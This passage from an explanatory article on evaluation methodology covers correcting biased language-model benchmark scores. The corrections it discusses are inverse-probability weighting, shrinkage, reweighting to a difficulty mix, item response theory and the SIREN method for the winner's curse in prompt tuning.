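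Xu and Wu also released every response, so other researchers can mark them differently. On IFBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below under marking that tolerates small formatting differences.

Xu and Wu dropped whole benchmarks rather than single items, so no item stayed in because a particular model had failed it. Their rule also treated the three models alike, so it is unlikely to favour the newer or the older ones. But it still selects for benchmarks on which these models' answers vary from run to run, and items with varying answers have more room to change. Between 12% and 24% of items changed reliably, depending on the benchmark and the pair of models. The share on MMLU-Pro would probably have been much lower. Xu and Wu therefore present their figures as estimates for informative benchmarks, not for every workload.

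The rule also misses some informative items. If GPT-5.4 never solves an item and both later models always do, the success rate has changed as much as it can, but the rule treats the item as uninformative because no model's rate lies between 10% and 90%. A rule that also counted large differences between the models would avoid this. Thirty items is also a small sample, so SuperGPQA's lead over GPQA Diamond could easily be luck. Because Xu and Wu set the screening answers aside, that luck could affect which benchmark they used but could not inflate the results they reported on it.

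### Weighting each kept item by its chance of being kept

A team that has already filtered its items can sometimes correct the bias by weighting each kept item in inverse proportion to its chance of passing the filter. Each kept item then also represents similar items that did not pass. The table applies these weights to the 1,000-item pool after a filter that requires one failure.

| | Easy | Middling | Hard | Total |
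|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being kept | 10% | 50% | 90% | |
| Items kept | 40 | 150 | 270 | 460 |
| Weight | 10 | 2 | 1.11 | |
| Items after weighting | 400 | 300 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Solved on a fresh run | 36 | 75 | 27 | 138 |
| Solved, after weighting | 360 | 150 | 30 | 540 |

The weights raise the model's score from 30% to 54%, which is its true accuracy on the pool. They also correct the score of any other model run on the kept items.

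The corrected score is less precise, because 40 easy items now supply two thirds of the total. Even if the team knows how many items of each kind the pool contained, the typical chance error is about 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 for a fresh run on the whole pool.

In practice, a team also has to estimate each item's chance of being kept. This takes extra runs of the filtering model, because every kept item failed the filtering run. Estimating the chances item by item is risky. An easy item has a 35% chance of succeeding on all ten extra runs, and the team would then estimate its chance of being kept as zero, which would make its weight infinite. Averaging over a group of similar items is safer.

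If a filter requires four failures, weighting can't reliably correct the score, however well the chances of survival are estimated. An easy item survives the filter with a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, so the expected number of easy survivors is 0.04. About 96% of the time, no easy items survive. The middling and hard items then get weights of 16 and 1.5, which restores those two groups to 300 each, but the weighted score is 30% because nothing represents the 400 easy items. In the other 4% of cases, usually a single easy item survives, with a weight of 10,000. The weighted score is then about 96% if the model solves that item and 2% if it doesn't. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but this doesn't help a team with one benchmark.

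### Shrinking noisy rates

Shrinkage moves each item's or scenario's observed rate towards the pool average, using the classical formula for regression to the mean. In the pilot of 100 safety scenarios, the pool average was 12%. With five runs per scenario, the observed rates have an expected variance of 0.0368, of which 0.0172 is noise between runs. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.0196, so the reliability is 0.0196/0.0368, or 0.53, and a corrected rate keeps 53% of the observed rate's distance from the pool average. An analyst can estimate all of these numbers from the pilot if the team ran each scenario at least twice and kept the results for the scenarios it dropped.

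| Bad runs out of five | Observed rate | Corrected rate | Expected rate on a fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| 1 | 20% | 16% | 13% |
| 2 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| 3 | 60% | 38% | 39% |
| 4 | 80% | 48% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 59% | 40% |

The corrected rates for the scenarios the team kept average about 33%, compared with 51% in the pilot and 36% on a fresh run. Shrinkage removes most of the error without any new runs. It does worst at the extremes, because the formula suits true rates that follow a bell curve and this pool contains only two kinds of scenario. A scenario with five bad runs out of five gets a corrected rate of 59%, although no scenario in the pool has a true rate above 40%.

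If an analyst had only the kept scenarios and shrank their rates towards the average of those rates, 51%, the overall error would not change. Even when shrinkage works, it only estimates the rates for the kept scenarios and does not make those scenarios typical.

### Reweighting to a target mix of difficulty

Sometimes the candidate pool isn't the population of interest. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) define a model's score relative to a target distribution, which specifies how common each level of difficulty should be. The score is the average of the model's success rates across levels, weighted by each level's share of the target distribution. A fresh run of the reference model on the 460 items kept after one failure would therefore support several different scores, depending on the target distribution.

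| Target mix | Easy | Middling | Hard | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept items, unweighted | 8.7% | 32.6% | 58.7% | 30% |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50% |
| Original pool | 40% | 30% | 30% | 54% |
| Mostly easy questions | 60% | 30% | 10% | 70% |

Each score is right for its own mix, so a team should choose the target mix before it sees the scores. Sun and colleagues suggest an even spread of difficulty as a neutral default when nobody knows the right mix.

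They also prove a limit on how much a mismatch can distort a comparison. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and one model's lead over another changes by at most L per unit of difficulty. The lead on the benchmark then differs from the lead under the target by at most L × W, where W is the average distance the items would have to move along the scale to match the target. For MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, W is 0.164 when the target is an even spread. If the lead changes by at most 5 points per tenth of the scale, the benchmark lead is off by at most 8.2 points, so a lead larger than that can't change sign.

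In their experiment, Sun and colleagues pruned items from each of eight mathematics benchmarks to approach an even spread, instead of weighting the items. They then checked whether the pruned benchmark's ranking of 12 models agreed better with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while random pruning gave 0.895. More than half of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. It did not improve for three of the eight. Weighting would have used all the items, so pruning may not be the best way to apply their idea.

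Reweighting by general difficulty may not fully correct a benchmark filtered on one model's failures. Suppose the difficulty ratings come from other models whose weaknesses are unrelated to the reference model's. The kept items will be rated no harder than the dropped ones, so reweighting changes nothing, and the reference model still scores 30% instead of 54%. Weights based on the reference model's own chance of answering each item correctly avoid this problem.

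Reweighting also needs items at every level of difficulty. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty that contains no items, a benchmark may never show it, however many times the team runs each item. Their method, BenchFill, uses a language model to rewrite existing items until one lands at the missing difficulty. In three tests, they trained a model to improve around a gap in a 30-item mathematics exam. The original exam never detected the improvement, but the exam with one BenchFill item added detected it every time. However, nearly all of the measured gain came from the added item, and a single item can't show how widely a model has improved. In one test, the model's success rate on that item must have risen by about 100 points, while its average on the other 30 rose by 0.2.

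Sun and colleagues estimated difficulty with item response theory, which fits an ability for each model and a difficulty for each item to the same table of results. It can also help when models have attempted different items, for example when some ran on the whole pool and others only on the hard set. In one simulation from *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026), eight security products faced different sets of easy and hard attacks, and a third of the combinations had no data. Ranking the products by average score gave a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, and ranking them by fitted ability gave 1.00.

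The simulated data followed the type of model Kang fitted to them, so results on real data would be less tidy. Kang also warns that the estimates can go wrong when the gaps in the data depend on the results, as they do after a failure filter. Including the reference model's filtering results for the whole pool should help, because they determined which items the other models never saw. Collecting more data may still help more, since Madaan and colleagues found that item response theory did little to reduce the noise in benchmark scores.

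### When a team tunes and scores on the same benchmark

The corrections so far deal with selected items. To correct the winner's curse among tuned prompts, Zhang and colleagues developed a method called SIREN in their work on MMLU-Pro. It has four steps:

1. Finish the tuning and freeze a shortlist of prompts.
2. Take a separate set of evaluation items and split it at random into two halves.
3. Use the scores on one half to give each prompt a weight, with better prompts getting more, and use the other half to measure the weighted average score.
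4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new splits, ten times in the main experiments, and average the results.

Within each split, one half of the items sets the weights and the other half is used to compute the reported score, so luck in the first half can't inflate the result. SIREN also calculates an uncertainty interval that accounts for the selection, without repeating the tuning.

In a simulation with 500 items, all the prompts were equally good, but the highest-scoring of 3 prompts scored 1.5 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 50 scored 4.0 points too high. SIREN's error stayed within 0.3 points. When one system had tried 50 prompts and an equally good one had tried 3, the system with 50 prompts had the higher top score 94% of the time.

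Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on real models, across 176 combinations of model, subject, tuning method and budget. SIREN's estimate was 0.24 points from its target on average, while the winning prompt's own score was 1.85 points from it. But that target is a weighted average of the shortlisted prompts' scores, and in these experiments the weights were nearly equal. If two prompts scored 40% and 30%, the better one would get a weight of only 52.5%. Much of the 1.85-point gap is therefore the real difference between the best prompt and an average one.

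When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target, the winner's score was off by 0.22 points and SIREN by 0.24. This second comparison probably understates the winner's error, because it treats each prompt's score on the observed items, including any luck, as its true score. The two comparisons leave the size of the winner's curse in these experiments unclear for a team that will deploy one prompt.

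The nearly equal weights are meant to keep the intervals reliable when two prompts are close. SIREN's calculation assumes that a small change in the scores causes a small change in the result. Always picking the top prompt breaks this assumption, because a small change usually has no effect but sometimes switches the winner. In a simulation with two prompts, 95% intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time under this hard selection. Coverage was worst when the prompts differed by roughly 4 to 6 points in accuracy. Identical prompts caused few problems because either choice gave the same accuracy, and with larger gaps the winner rarely changed. Soft weights kept coverage between 93.7% and 96.0%. These weights were less equal than those in the main experiments, so a team can favour the better prompts more strongly and still get reliable intervals.

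A team that wants to know how well its whole tuning procedure works can instead repeat the tuning and test each winner on unseen items. Zhang and colleagues did this 20 times for one model on law questions. The winners averaged 32.4%, and SIREN's estimate was 32.7%. This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one setting, and they don't claim that the two methods are equivalent. Neither method corrects for how the team chose the evaluation items. If those items are a model's past failures, the result describes only items of that kind.

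### Which correction to use

If the candidate pool still exists, the simplest correction is to run the compared models on a random sample of the dropped items. This works even where weighting items by their chance of being kept fails. When the filter requires four failures, it keeps 216 items, or 21.6% of the pool, and the reference model scores 13.5% on them. On a random sample of 100 dropped items, it would score about 65%. Weighting the two scores by their shares of the pool gives 0.216 × 13.5% + 0.784 × 65% ≈ 54%, with a typical error of just under 4 points. The same calculation works for every other model and doesn't require estimating any item's chance of being kept. Weighting by those chances is mainly useful when the team has the filtering results but can no longer run models on the dropped items.

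If only the kept items are available, a team can still rerun the models, leaving out those used for filtering and their close relatives. Reweighting to a stated mix of difficulty is reasonable if each level still has a few dozen items, because even 40 easy items made the corrected score in the example about twice as noisy. If a level is missing, someone has to write new items for it. Shrinkage is possible only if the pool's average and the number of runs were also published.

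If only a score was published, the most useful other fact is the size of the original pool. When the filter dropped the items that one model answered correctly in a single run, the share dropped is that model's accuracy on the pool in that run. For example, if a paper reports keeping 460 of 1,000 candidates, the model's accuracy was 54%. When the filter kept only items the model failed several times, the share dropped is only an upper limit on its accuracy. In this example, that limit would be 78% if the filter required four failures.

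If a model took no part in the filtering, its score on the kept items and the pool size give a range for its accuracy on the full pool. Suppose it scores 42% on the 460 kept items, which is 193 right answers. Its accuracy on the full pool is 19% if it would fail every dropped item and 73% if it would solve them all. A reader willing to assume that it does at least as well on the dropped items as on the kept ones can raise the lower limit to 42%. Without the pool size, a reader can't calculate even this range.
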